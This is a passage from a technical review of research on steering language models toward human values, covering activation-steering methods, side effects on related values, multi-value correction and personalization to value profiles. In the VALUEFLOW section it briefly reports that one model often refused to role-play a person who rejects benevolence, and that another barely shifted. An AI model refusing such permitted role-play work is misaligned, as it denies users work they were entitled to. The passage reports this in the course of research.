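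Han and colleagues also searched for values in individual neurons, units within each layer that add a fixed vector to the residual stream. Amplifying the neurons aligned with the shared axes raised English scores by 1.28 points in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.66 for neurons unique to the prompted directions and 0.03 for those unique to the intrinsic ones. Yet only 5% to 9% of the neurons they selected were recognizably connected to a value. They list the same three shared neurons for power and conformity, and one of these responds to language about safety, approval and consent. The meaning of a value therefore seems to be spread over many neurons that also serve other purposes, which makes a direction a better target for steering than any single neuron.

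## Effects on the other values when one value is steered

Steering a model along the direction for one value may also change its other values. *Steering Geometry* treats side effects that follow Schwartz's circle as a sign that the direction captures what the value means, while other studies treat every side effect as an error to remove.

### Twenty values and 26,428 examples

*Steering Geometry* (September 2026) is the most detailed comparison of value directions with the circle. Each of its 26,428 examples contains a question, a value, an answer that expresses the value and an answer that doesn't. Nearly 97% come from a collection of arguments that people had labeled with values. The researchers turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used a supporting premise as the answer expressing the value. A language model wrote the other answer, for instance by objecting to the cost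 or citing a counterexample. The researchers checked 100 of the model's answers by hand and judged 89 valid.

The two answers differ in more than the value they express. One comes from a person and supports a proposal, while the other comes from a model and usually objects to it. All twenty value directions probably share this difference. Subtracting the average of the directions removes it from the comparison with the circle, but the vectors that steer the model still contain it.

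The labels may also produce part of the circular pattern. The 9,324 arguments yielded more than 25,000 examples because people often labeled one argument with several values. An argument labeled with both security and conformity makes the directions for those two values more alike, regardless of how the model represents them.

### Seven steering methods

The researchers compared seven methods in two families. They call the first family distribution-driven, because its methods start from where the activations for the two kinds of answer lie:

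- **CAA** (contrastive activation addition) averages the differences between the two sets of activations.
- **SAS** (sparse activation steering) does the same after a sparse autoencoder, a second network, has rewritten the activations as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at once.
- **SphericalSteer** rotates an activation toward the CAA direction without changing its length.
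- **ODESteer** moves an activation in small steps toward the region that a classifier associates with the value.

The other family, which they call behavior-centric, starts from the model's output:

- **OPT** adjusts a vector until adding it makes the preferred answer likely and the other answer unlikely.
- **BiPO** trains a vector with an objective like that of DPO, so that adding it favors one answer and subtracting it favors the other.
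- **COLD-Steer** estimates how one step of training on the examples would change the activations, and adds that change.

The difference matters because OPT and BiPO accept any vector that produces the right choice, and a space with thousands of dimensions may contain many such vectors. Some may have little to do with how the model represents the value, whereas an average of activation differences has to reflect the answers.

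Some of these methods don't add a fixed vector, so the researchers defined each method's value direction as the average difference between activations with and without steering. They used 200 examples per value, 90% for building the directions and 10% for testing.

### How well the directions match the circle

The table gives the rank correlation between the 190 observed similarities and those the circle predicts. "Gain" is the increase, in percentage points, in how often the model picks the answer that expresses the steered value. The last row uses the model's ordinary activations for answers that express each value.

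| Method | Qwen3.5-9B, base | Qwen3.5-9B, instruction-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B, base | Gain, Qwen base | Gain, Llama base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
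| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| No steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | – | – |

Every distribution-driven method fits the circle better than the model's ordinary activations do, and every behavior-centric method fits it worse. The two families' correlations don't overlap in any column. The four better methods aren't independent evidence, though, because SphericalSteer uses the CAA direction and SAS also averages differences.

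*Steering Geometry* concludes that behavior-centric methods steer about as well as the others but may rely on shortcuts. On Qwen, the gains are similar, apart from COLD-Steer's. On Llama, however, the three methods that best fit the circle gained 18 to 20 points, while the behavior-centric methods gained 6 to 8. The behavior-centric vectors may have fitted the circle poorly on Llama partly because they captured the values poorly in every respect. Small differences in gain mean little in either model, because the test has only about 400 questions, or about 20 per value, so one point represents about four questions.

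Even the best correlation, 0.51, is moderate. The circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ranks (0.51² = 0.26). The published p-value overstates the certainty of the relationship because it was calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent.

Another measure gives a similar impression. It is the average cosine between closely related values minus the average cosine between values in opposing higher-order groups. SAS scored 0.40, while a perfect circle would score roughly 1.5.

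The match is fairly robust to the choice of examples and their wording. The correlation for CAA on Qwen was 0.44 with a fresh set of examples and 0.46 with every question and answer paraphrased. Because the same model paraphrased both answers, differences between human and machine writing can't explain the circular pattern.

The correlations fell when the researchers favored arguments with a single value label, which made up about half of the new set. CAA dropped from 0.46 to 0.32 on Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 on Llama, and SAS on Qwen dropped from 0.51 to 0.31. The researchers note that the figure for ordinary activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, and attribute the declines partly to the changed mix of examples. But if overlapping labels create part of the circle, they should do so in ordinary activations too, so the drop there doesn't rule out overlap as a source of the circle. A set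 with only single-label arguments would be a better test, but some values have too few of them.

The difference between the families also appears with the values of moral foundations theory, which divides six moral concerns into two groups. Distribution-driven directions were more similar within the groups than between them, by 0.04 to 0.10, while behavior-centric directions showed almost no consistent difference. The theory doesn't place its concerns on a circle, so these results can't support the circular order.

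### Model size, family and instruction tuning

Larger models match the circle better within each family that the researchers tested. These are the rank correlations for CAA:

| Family | Smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.25 (0.8B), 0.34 (2B), 0.41 (4B), 0.46 (9B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.24 (7B), 0.31 (14B), 0.33 (32B) |
| Gemma 3 | 0.13 (1B), 0.30 (4B), 0.41 (12B) |

Model size matters less than these rows suggest, because a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters does as well as a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion. Strong general ability doesn't guarantee a high score either. Gemma 4 31B, one of the strongest open models in the study, scored 0.38, below the Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters.

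Comparisons between individual models are less certain. *Steering Geometry* lists Falcon-7B at 0.20, Mistral-7B at 0.32 and Llama-3.1-8B at 0.37, and cites these figures as evidence that newer designs organize values better. Elsewhere it gives 0.50 for the same method on Llama-3.1-8B. The two Llama figures differ by 0.13, slightly more than the difference of 0.12 between Falcon and Mistral.

Instruction tuning lowered the correlation for all seven methods. The correlation for SAS, the best method, fell from 0.51 to 0.33, and CAA's fell by about half. A model could score about 0.33 just by treating the parts of each broad value as similar, so the tuned model's correlation is little evidence that neighboring and opposing values are in the right places.

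This matters in practice because most people use instruction-tuned models. However, the researchers compared only one pair of models and didn't identify the cause. Tuning may blur the relations between values, or it may hide them by adding something else to the activations, such as a tendency to give balanced answers.

### Measuring changes in the other values

Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects, so the researchers also measured how steering toward each value changed the model's choices on the other nineteen. The resulting transfer matrix has a row for each steered value, a column for each measured value and 380 entries off the diagonal. Each entry is based on about 20 questions, so one changed answer moves it by about 5 percentage points.

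Before comparing the matrix with the circle, the researchers subtract its row and column averages. In its standard form, the calculation is

residual = change − row average − column average + overall average.

An invented corner of such a matrix shows what this does, with all changes in percentage points:

| Steered toward | Change in power | Change in universalism | Residual, power | Residual, universalism |
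|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | +12 | +6 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Benevolence | +4 | +8 | −2.5 | +2.5 |

All four changes are positive, and steering toward achievement made the model choose universalism more often than before. Each pair of values seems to suppress the other only in the residuals, which match the circle perfectly, with achievement going with power and benevolence with universalism.

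When *Steering Geometry* reports that steering suppresses opposing values, it therefore means that they rise less or fall more than expected. The paper publishes uncentered changes only for the steered value, averaged over all twenty values (the gains of 5.5 to 19.9 points in the table of methods). These gains show that steering works, but not whether steering toward power makes a model choose universalism less often than before.

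The scores of many opposing values may have risen. If all twenty vectors favor answers that support a proposal over answers that object to it, steering toward any value will raise the scores of the other nineteen, and the subtraction will hide the increase.

The average residual falls more steadily with distance around the circle under distribution-driven methods than under behavior-centric ones. The researchers scored this trend over the ten distances, with 1 for a steady fall. Distribution-driven methods scored 0.33 to 0.83 on Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 on Llama. Behavior-centric methods scored 0.08 to 0.20 on Qwen and below zero on Llama. Ten unrelated numbers typically score about 0.33 above or below zero, so chance could explain the lowest distribution-driven scores but not the highest.

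*Steering Geometry* also argues that a method's fit to the circle predicts its side effects better than its success on the target value does. Across seven methods and two models, fit had a rank correlation of 0.84 with one measure of side effects, and success had one of 0.78. These figures are practically the same, given only 14 closely related data points. On a second measure, based on higher-order groups, the advantage of fit was larger, at 0.18.

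### Leakage and edited neurons

In *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the same side effects as a fault, which they call leakage. They steered LLaMA-3-8B with ConVA, Jin and colleagues' method, but switched off its gate so that it would steer every answer. They found that steering toward achievement also raised power, stimulation and several values from other parts of the circle.

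Their measure counts only increases. If steering toward value *i* raises value *j*, the ratio is

leakage ratio = rise in *j* when steering toward *i* / rise in *j* when steering toward *j*.

The measure counts a fall in another value as zero. It therefore penalizes a rise in power when the target is achievement, even though Schwartz's theory predicts that rise, and ignores a fall in universalism, however large. Random fluctuations also increase the measure, because only the upward ones count.

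With ConVA, steering toward one value raised another, on average over all pairs of values, 0.67 times as much as steering toward that other value directly.

The method that Yang and colleagues propose, NeVA, changes individual neurons instead of adding one vector to the residual stream. At every token, a neuron's activation *m* determines how much of its fixed vector it adds. NeVA works as follows:

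1. Train a classifier at each layer to recognize the target value, and keep only the layers where it is at least 95% accurate.
2. Compute the cosine *s* between each neuron's vector and the classifier's direction, and select the roughly 3% of neurons with the strongest cosines, positive or negative.
3. As the model writes, replace each selected neuron's activation with *m* × (1 + sign(*m*) × sign(*s*) × *β*), where *β* is usually 0.9.

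If a neuron's vector points toward the value, an activation of 2 becomes 3.8 and an activation of −2 becomes −0.2. If the vector points away from the value, 2 becomes 0.2 and −2 becomes −3.8. All four changes favor the value.

NeVA raised the target values more than ConVA. For instance, the share of answers that put achievement first rose from 6% without steering to 28% with ConVA and 52% with NeVA. General knowledge scores fell by less than two points with either method. Editing randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, so the selection finds neurons that affect the value.

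The average leakage ratio fell to 0.40, which Yang and colleagues describe as a 40% reduction in unintended activation. But the ratio would fall even if leakage stayed the same, because NeVA raises the target values more. If steering toward power raised achievement by 11 points with either method, the ratio would be 11/22, or 0.50, with ConVA and 11/46, or 0.24, with NeVA. Under the average ratios, achievement would rise by about 15 points with ConVA and 18 with NeVA. Values such as power and conformity may also inflate ConVA's average, because ConVA hardly raised them even when steering toward them, and dividing by a small gain produces a large ratio.

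NeVA is therefore more selective, producing more of the target value for a given amount of leakage. The ratios don't show that the other values move less. Those values may still move, because the changes to the edited neurons add up to a vector that can point partly toward them.

The remaining leakage was more concentrated within the target value's own higher-order group, as expected from Schwartz's circle. Yang and colleagues accept some leakage between related values as a structural limit, since the values are not independent.

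### Correcting for overlapping directions

In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) try to remove spillover completely. Their method is for users who want to adjust several values at once, each by a chosen amount.

The inner product of two directions of length one is the cosine of the angle between them. It is also how far a push of 1 along one direction moves the activation along the other. If the directions for security and conformity have a cosine of 0.7, a push of 1 toward security also moves the activation 0.7 toward conformity.

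To cancel this, the correction adds more of the security direction and subtracts some of the conformity direction. The two amounts, *x* and *y*, have to satisfy

*x* + 0.7*y* = 1 (the push along security)

0.7*x* + *y* = 0 (the push along conformity).

The solution is *x* = 1/0.51 ≈ 1.96 and *y* = −0.7/0.51 ≈ −1.37.

| Steering toward security | Security direction added | Conformity direction added | Push along security | Push along conformity | Length of the added vector |
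|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Corrected | 1.96 | −1.37 | 1 | 0 | 1.40 |

The corrected vector is 40% longer, and strong steering can degrade a model's text. If an operator keeps the vector's length at 1, its component along security falls to 0.71.

For any number of values, Pan and colleagues collect the inner products in a matrix *G* and the requested pushes in a list *w*. The amounts to add are

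amounts = *G*⁻¹*w*,

where *G*⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix. The calculation requires no training, and it works exactly for the activation at the layer where the operator adds the vector. Later layers may still mix the values, because they don't process activations in a purely additive way.

The main test steered Llama-3.2-3B on 200 questions about climate. The four values were factual accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and obligations to future generations, so this was not a test of Schwartz's list. A language model compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and judged which put more emphasis on each value. A result of 50% means no change. The net effect is the result for the steered value minus the average result for the other three.

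| Steering with average differences | Target | Other values | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9% |
| Corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0% |

The correction more than doubled the net effect, and about four fifths of that improvement came from pushing the other values below their level in the unsteered model. Without the correction they stood at 49.4%, so on average there was no rise to remove. A decrease is also a side effect, for example when a user asks for more factual accuracy and gets an answer that gives less weight to social justice. Some of this may be unavoidable in an answer of limited length, because addressing one concern leaves less space for others.

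In a smaller test with 20 questions, steering one value also affected the others, and the correction reduced this spillover. At the greatest strength, the correction lowered the other values from 62.7% to 47.3% and raised the target value from 74.4% to 80.0%. At the strength used in the main test, it hardly changed the other values (63.7% without it and 63.3% with it).

In one published example, someone asks a model steered toward factual accuracy how to get a landlord to install better insulation. Without the correction, the answer focuses on cost savings and property value, which belong to technology and economics. With the correction, it suggests inspecting the attic and walls, taking photographs as evidence and measuring the insulation.

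The improvement was smaller in larger models. The net effect rose from 1.0% to 3.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and by 4.7 points in Qwen2.5-7B. Instructing the model to emphasize the target value worked at least as well as corrected steering in the main test, with a net effect of 16.9%. Combining the instruction with corrected steering raised the net effect to 27.7%, which suggests that the two methods work in partly different ways.

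Pan and colleagues also found that about three quarters of the variation among the four overlapping directions lies along a single axis, to which all four contribute nearly equally. They interpret this axis as a general tendency to be opinionated.

Steering toward any value can make a model take a stronger stand, which raises many values at once. This may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Yang and colleagues count the rise as leakage, while *Steering Geometry* removes it by subtracting averages before looking for the circle. Both results can be true of the same vectors, since all the values may rise, with the target's neighbors rising more than its opposites.

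### Separate directions without separate control

Steering with directions that barely overlap worked no better than uncorrected steering with heavily overlapping ones, although it should control each value separately if overlap causes spillover. Pan and colleagues took the barely overlapping directions from classifiers that detect which values a question involves. The cosines between these directions were all between −0.12 and 0.21, but steering with them had a net effect of only 5.8%.

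Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, deliberately built directions with little overlap for 21 values that companies expect of employees and AI agents, such as confidentiality, innovation and integrity. They started from the usual contrast between an answer that respects all the values relevant to a situation and an answer that violates them. In three models, the directions from this contrast had average cosines between 0.91 and 0.94, so they all represented roughly the same thing, compliance in general.

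Value-isolating activation steering (VIAS) changes the examples by having the model answer the same workplace question twice, once with a prompt that lists every relevant value and once with a prompt that omits one. The researchers keep the pair only if the first answer respects the omitted value, the second does not, and the answers still respect at least half of the other values. The average size of the cosines fell to 0.09 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.10 in Mistral-7B and 0.45 in Phi-3.5-mini.

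Mittal and colleagues then checked whether each direction mainly affected its own value. They divided the average change in the target value by the average size of the changes in the other values, so a selective method should score well above 1.

| Model | Average size of cosine | Target change / other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.09 | −0.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.10 | −0.14 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.45 | 0.45 |

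In the two models with the least overlap, steering toward a value lowered compliance with it on average. Mittal and colleagues conclude that less overlap doesn't by itself give independent control.

Noise may account for the low cosines. The filter left only 384 pairs for Qwen, or about 18 per value, and the two answers in a pair come from nearly identical prompts. A direction estimated from a few small differences will contain a lot of random variation, and random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so poorly estimated directions can look well separated.

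The vectors were still useful when the goal was to respect all the values together. Adding a combined vector to a prompt that listed the relevant values raised the share of fully compliant answers from 67.4% to 69.6% in Qwen, from 72.1% to 75.2% in Mistral and from 60.5% to 72.6% in Phi. The gains in Qwen and Mistral were not statistically significant.

### Causal graphs of values

An operator could try to predict side effects instead of preventing them. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with causal graphs, in which an arrow from one value to another means that changing the first should change the second. Schwartz's circle has no such arrows, because the conflict between two values is the same in both directions.

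The researchers gave Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B a questionnaire covering 17 traits and values, such as empathy, resilience, achievement and uncertainty avoidance. They strengthened 25 sparse-autoencoder features one at a time, and for each feature the models answered in 100 invented roles and once without a role. An algorithm then searched the 2,525 sets of answers for causal links. It keeps a link between two values if they remain correlated after accounting for other values, and infers the direction of some links from the pattern of the rest.

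For comparison, GPT-4o drew a graph based on Schwartz's theory and common sense. The researchers tested both graphs on new roles and new questions. A good graph should have a high figure for the values it predicts will change and a low one for the values it predicts won't.

| Model and steering method | Model's own graph: expected to change | Model's own graph: not expected | GPT-4o's graph: expected to change | GPT-4o's graph: not expected |
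|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role prompts | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma, features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, role prompts | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The graphs drawn from the models' own answers had some success at predicting which other values would change, especially for features in Llama. GPT-4o's graph was worse than no graph, because the values it predicted would change did so less often than the others. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' value structures differ markedly from those of people.

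The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because GPT-4o's graph is a guess about human values and Schwartz's theory doesn't cover several of the 17 items, such as anxiety disorder. The researchers also asked 47 people which values cause which, with similar results, but people may be wrong about how their own values affect one another. A fair comparison would need experiments like Maio's, which changed some of people's values and measured the others.

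The models' own graphs may also misrepresent cause and effect. Assigning a model a role, such as energy manager, can change many values directly, and the algorithm may then draw arrows between values that changed only because of the role. Role prompts changed an average of 14.6 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, while steering a single feature changed just over 4 in either model. The test also counts any change in a value as a success, whether it rises or falls, so it can't show whether strengthening one value weakens the opposing ones.

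### A circle has only two dimensions

The goals of matching the circle and of setting each value separately conflict mathematically. For two values at angles *a* and *b*, the circle predicts a similarity of

cos(*a* − *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* + sin *a* sin *b*.

The right-hand side is the inner product of (cos *a*, sin *a*) and (cos *b*, sin *b*). So on a perfect circle, two numbers fully describe each value's direction, and all the directions lie in one plane, however many values there are.

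An operator who adds a vector in this plane chooses only its length *s* and its angle *c*. The push along a value at angle *a* is

*s* × cos(*a* − *c*),

which is always a wave around the circle. The part of any vector outside the plane has no effect on these pushes.

Hedonism, achievement and power are neighbors on an evenly spaced circle of ten values. The formula makes the push along achievement equal to the sum of the pushes along the other two divided by 2 cos 36°, or 1.62, so an operator cannot raise both hedonism and power without also raising achievement. For example, pushing hedonism and power up by 1 each pushes achievement up by 1.24 and benevolence, which is opposite achievement on the circle, down by 1.24. The same formula gives the pushes along the other six values.

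The correction that Pan and colleagues propose fails here because it requires inverting the matrix of inner products, which is possible only if no direction is a combination of the others. Nineteen evenly spaced values on a perfect circle vary along only two independent dimensions. The matrix's eigenvalues, which measure the variation along each dimension, are therefore 9.5 for those two and zero for the other seventeen, and inverting the matrix would mean dividing by zero.

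Real steering directions don't form a perfect circle, so some vector will usually raise one value and leave the others alone. But the closer the directions are to a circle, the longer that vector must be, which makes it harder to use. Suppose there are nineteen values, and a tenth of each direction's squared length is unique to its value while the rest follows the circle. The corrected vector must then be about three times as long as the original direction. If only a hundredth is unique, it must be more than nine times as long.

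In the first of these cases, only about 0.1% of the corrected vector's squared length lies in the plane of the circle. Nearly all of it comes from the small part of the value's direction that no other value shares. That part might reflect what distinguishes security from conformity, or it might reflect vocabulary, topics and noise. Pan and colleagues found that their correction can't supply a signal that a direction lacks. With one way of building directions, corrected steering toward social justice raised the other values more than it raised social justice.

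The condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, shows how close a matrix is to having no inverse. It was 24 for the four climate values and 330 when Pan and colleagues used twelve. Corrected steering still had a positive net effect of 17.8% with twelve values. But these twelve overlap for several reasons, including the shared tendency to be opinionated, so the result doesn't show how the correction would perform on directions that closely follow Schwartz's circle.

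A milder correction would be to subtract the average of the value directions from each one before steering. This would remove what all the values share but preserve the circle, so steering toward security would still push toward conformity and away from self-direction. It would not allow each value to be controlled separately, because the centered directions sum to zero and their matrix therefore has no inverse.

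The right correction depends on the request. Someone who asks for an answer from a security-minded person probably expects related values to change too, while someone who asks only for more attention to security does not. Pan and colleagues let users change related values together by giving each one a weight. But if the values formed a perfect circle, a model could match those weights exactly only if they followed a wave around it. If a person's nineteen centered priorities were unrelated to one another, a wave could capture only about a ninth of their variation.

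## Steering toward a person's whole value profile

People hold all of Schwartz's values but rank them differently. A model that adapts to one person therefore has to follow that person's ranking, which is harder than maximizing a single value. Researchers can give the model the full ranking, select the few values relevant to the question, or set a separate strength for each value. They score the result by comparing the values in an answer with the person's priorities, or by checking whether the model picks the answer that fits those priorities.

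### Selecting two values for each question

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, by Rashon Poole and Farnaz Jahanbakhsh, compares full rankings with selected values. The rankings come from 959 people in a nationally representative US sample who filled in the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. After mean-centering the scores, Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose 152 profiles that differed from one another as much as possible, with eight profiles ranking each of the nineteen values first. Dominance therefore comes first as often as caring, although people usually rank it near the bottom, so averages over the 152 profiles don't describe typical users.

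The test also needed questions on which people with different priorities would want different advice. Language models wrote dilemmas that set a value from one higher-order group against a value from another, with a short answer for each side. A panel of models discarded one-sided or mislabeled dilemmas, which left 1,501. Only about a third of the possible pairs of values from different groups come from opposing groups. The rest come from adjacent groups, and some are neighbors on the circle, such as power and security. Many of the dilemmas therefore do not involve the conflicts that Schwartz's theory predicts to be strongest.

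Such conflicts are rare in the opening messages of real chatbot conversations. In a sample of 10,000, only 92 messages asked for personal advice, and 23 of those involved central values from different groups.

For each question, a language model rates the relevance of every value as 0, 0.5 or 1. The method then computes

score = the person's centered priority × relevance

and selects the two values with the highest scores. In one published dilemma, someone can take a funded six-month residency to make a series about street vendors, but also organizes medicine deliveries for older neighbors and helps a sister with newborn twins. The numbers below are invented, but they fit the published description of the user.

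| Value | Person's priority | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction in action | +1.1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Achievement | +1.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Dependability | +0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Caring | 0.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Control of resources | +1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpersonal conformity | −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.35 |

The method selects self-direction and achievement. It leaves out control of resources, which is also a high priority for the person, because the question doesn't involve it. The prompt defines the two selected values and instructs the model to prioritize them over up to two relevant values that the person rates below their own average, in this case interpersonal conformity. In the published example, the model recommended staying home when given only the person's demographics, and taking the residency when given information about the person's values.

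The selection can depend heavily on the relevance ratings. If the model had rated achievement 0 instead of 0.5, dependability would have taken its place, and the advice might have leaned toward staying. The formula also gives odd results when a question involves little that the person cares about, because an irrelevant value scores 0, which is higher than the score of any relevant value that the person rates below average.

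### How closely the answers matched

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested three ways of applying the two selected values to Llama-3.1-8B: a prompt alone, the prompt with activation steering, and the prompt with small trained adapters, one for each value. They also tested steering and adapters without the prompt. They used each method to answer 132 of the dilemmas for all 152 profiles, for a total of 20,064 answers per method.

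On a scale of 1 to 6, GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. The profile match is the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's priorities, counting only the values relevant to the dilemma. With six relevant values, an answer that expressed the person's top two equally strongly and the other four equally weakly would score 0.83. GPT-4o also rated, from 1 to 5, how well the reasoning in each answer supported its recommendation.

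| Method | Profile match | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Demographics in the prompt | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Two selected values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering | 0.34 | 3.46 |
| Trained adapters | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| Selected values in the prompt and activation steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Selected values in the prompt and trained adapters | 0.52 | 3.41 |

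Telling the model a person's age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation had almost no effect on the match. Such facts evidently can't replace information about the person's values, at least with this model.

Selecting two values worked better than giving the full profile, but the advantage seems to come from telling the model which values to downplay on the particular question. Removing the clause about lower-priority values reduced the match from 0.36 to 0.30, about the same as with the full profile. The full profile also listed the person's low priorities, but it didn't identify which ones were relevant to the question.

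The drop in reasoning may be smaller than the table suggests. When 52 people rated a sample of the same answers, the unmodified model averaged 4.10 and the adapter with the prompt 3.88, a drop of 0.22. GPT-4o's ratings of that sample fell by 0.56. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that GPT-4o penalizes answers for the values they favor, even though it was instructed not to. The human ratings are only a rough check, because raters barely agreed with each other about the same answer (a weighted kappa of 0.10, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

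The prompt appears to matter more with a second model, Qwen3-8B. Putting the two selected values in the prompt gave a match of 0.54 on its own. Adapters raised this to 0.59, while activation steering added nothing and lowered the reasoning score from 3.49 to 2.74. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could be steered only by prompt, which raised its match from 0.06 to 0.35.

### Self-enhancement profiles

The best method matched some people much better than others. The match was 0.41 for people who ranked dominance first and 0.61 for people who ranked protection of nature first. Self-enhancement profiles were the hardest to match overall, which the researchers attribute to the cautious, helpful defaults that models acquire in training.

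The model's defaults seem to matter mainly as a starting point. Steering improved the match at least as much for ambitious users as for altruistic ones, but the match started lower for ambitious users. Before steering, it was −0.04 for people who put dominance first and 0.24 for those who put nature first. The best method raised it by 0.45 for the first group and 0.37 for the second. The average gain was 0.43 across all the self-enhancement values and 0.36 across the values of care and universalism.

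With or without personalization, someone who wants advice that takes money and status seriously gets a poorer match than someone who wants advice about helping others.

### What human readers noticed

Poole and Jahanbakhsh also asked 51 people each to rate the values expressed in ten answers, half from the unmodified model and half from the model with two selected values in its prompt. On the six-point scale, ratings of the selected values rose by 0.19, from 4.44 to 4.62 (both rounded). Ratings of other relevant values stayed at about 4.0, and ratings of irrelevant values at about 3.2.

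The rise is statistically significant (p = 0.031) but small enough that an individual user might not notice it. The test covered only the prompt, however, and readers might see a larger difference in answers from the trained adapters.

Opposing values may have fallen even though the average for other relevant values didn't change, because increases in neighboring values could have offset the decreases. For example, if steering toward achievement raised power by 0.2 in one answer and lowered benevolence by 0.2 in another, as the circle predicts, the average change would be zero. The average also draws on few ratings, since participants rated only three relevant values per answer, which usually left one besides the two selected.

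The researchers could check this by sorting the unselected values by their distance from the selected ones. They could also separately average the values they prompted the model to downplay. Without these checks, their study supports the claim that a model can follow a person's priorities better, but not that it makes the trade-offs Schwartz's circle predicts. The researchers assume those trade-offs when they explain why two steering vectors are enough, since each vector should also move the neighbors and opposites of its target value.

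### Setting a strength for each value

A ranking shows which value comes first but not by how much. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can express a value at a requested strength, from −2 (strongly rejects) to +2 (strongly values). Most of their prompts extend value anchoring with words such as "slightly" and "strongly". They tested ten models on 500 questions, using Schwartz's ten values plus humility and face, and values from three other theories.

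Measuring strength is the hard part. When several language models rated the same texts from −10 to 10, they disagreed about whether a text supports or opposes the value in 48% of cases. Kim and colleagues therefore had models compare texts instead. In their statistical model, the probability that a judge ranks text A above text B is

e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*),

where *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two texts. If a reference text has a strength of 1 and the judge ranks an answer above it 73% of the time, the answer's strength is 2. To score an answer, a judge model ranks it among five reference texts with known strengths, and repeats this with three sets of texts. The result goes back onto the scale from −10 to 10.

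Comparisons reduced disagreement about direction from 48% to 29%. Some of this improvement may come simply from combining many judgments, which makes any score steadier than a single rating.

The models differed widely in how far they moved. Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 shifted strongly in both directions. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet hardly moved when the prompt told them to reject benevolence. Claude often refused to play someone who rejects benevolence, while Phi-4 refused much less often and gave balanced answers, such as splitting money between a charity and a luxury. Among the values, conformity barely moved, hedonism rose more easily than it fell, and security mostly fell because it started high.

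Kim and colleagues then set two values at once, using Schwartz's theory to choose similar and opposing pairs. The effects of similar values, such as benevolence and universalism, roughly added up. With opposing values, the models tended to favor one over the other. When the models were prompted to reject both conformity and hedonism, for example, one value fell sharply while the other fell little or rose.

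The researchers had expected both values to fall equally in that case, but Schwartz's circle doesn't predict this. If steering pushed a model around an evenly spaced circle of ten values, rejecting hedonism would raise conformity by 0.81 times as much as it lowered hedonism. Rejecting both at strength 2 would change each by only −2 + 1.62 = −0.38. The circle also can't explain why one value ends up stronger than the other.

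A test with five values, set at +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2, produced a similar result. The value at +2 largely determined the answer, and negative targets weakened a value more often than they reversed it. When universalism was at +2 and benevolence at −2, benevolence ended up near neutral. Ignoring the other three values, the same arithmetic gives −0.38 for benevolence, but only +0.38 for universalism, which usually prevailed. The models seem to follow strong positive requests more readily than negative ones. This is a serious limitation because a person's whole profile contains many low priorities. Overlapping directions also limit how independently the values can be set.

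Profiles helped only a little in predicting the most common survey answers of 22 US demographic groups. Compared with naming the group, a Schwartz profile raised average accuracy from 56.5% to 58.6% in Qwen3-32B, from 53.2% to 57.8% in Phi-4 and from 57.5% to 58.2% in GLM-4. Profiles based on the moral duties listed by the philosopher W. D. Ross did about as well (59.1%, 56.3% and 59.4%), so the benefit doesn't depend on Schwartz's list of values.

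### Reward models and long profiles

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers or chooses the better of two. If the reward model ignores a person's profile, training with it won't make the language model follow that profile. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in this role: four general language models and two specialized reward models.

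Ghate and colleagues' benchmark uses the World Values Survey rather than Schwartz's circle. It places people on two axes, from traditional to secular values and from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. They took 18 respondents with different combinations of survey answers and gave each 16 sets of style preferences, such as warm or cold and wordy or brief. These 288 artificial users, together with 24 questions and varied pairs of answers, produce 165,888 comparisons. In each, the reward model has to choose the answer that fits the user.

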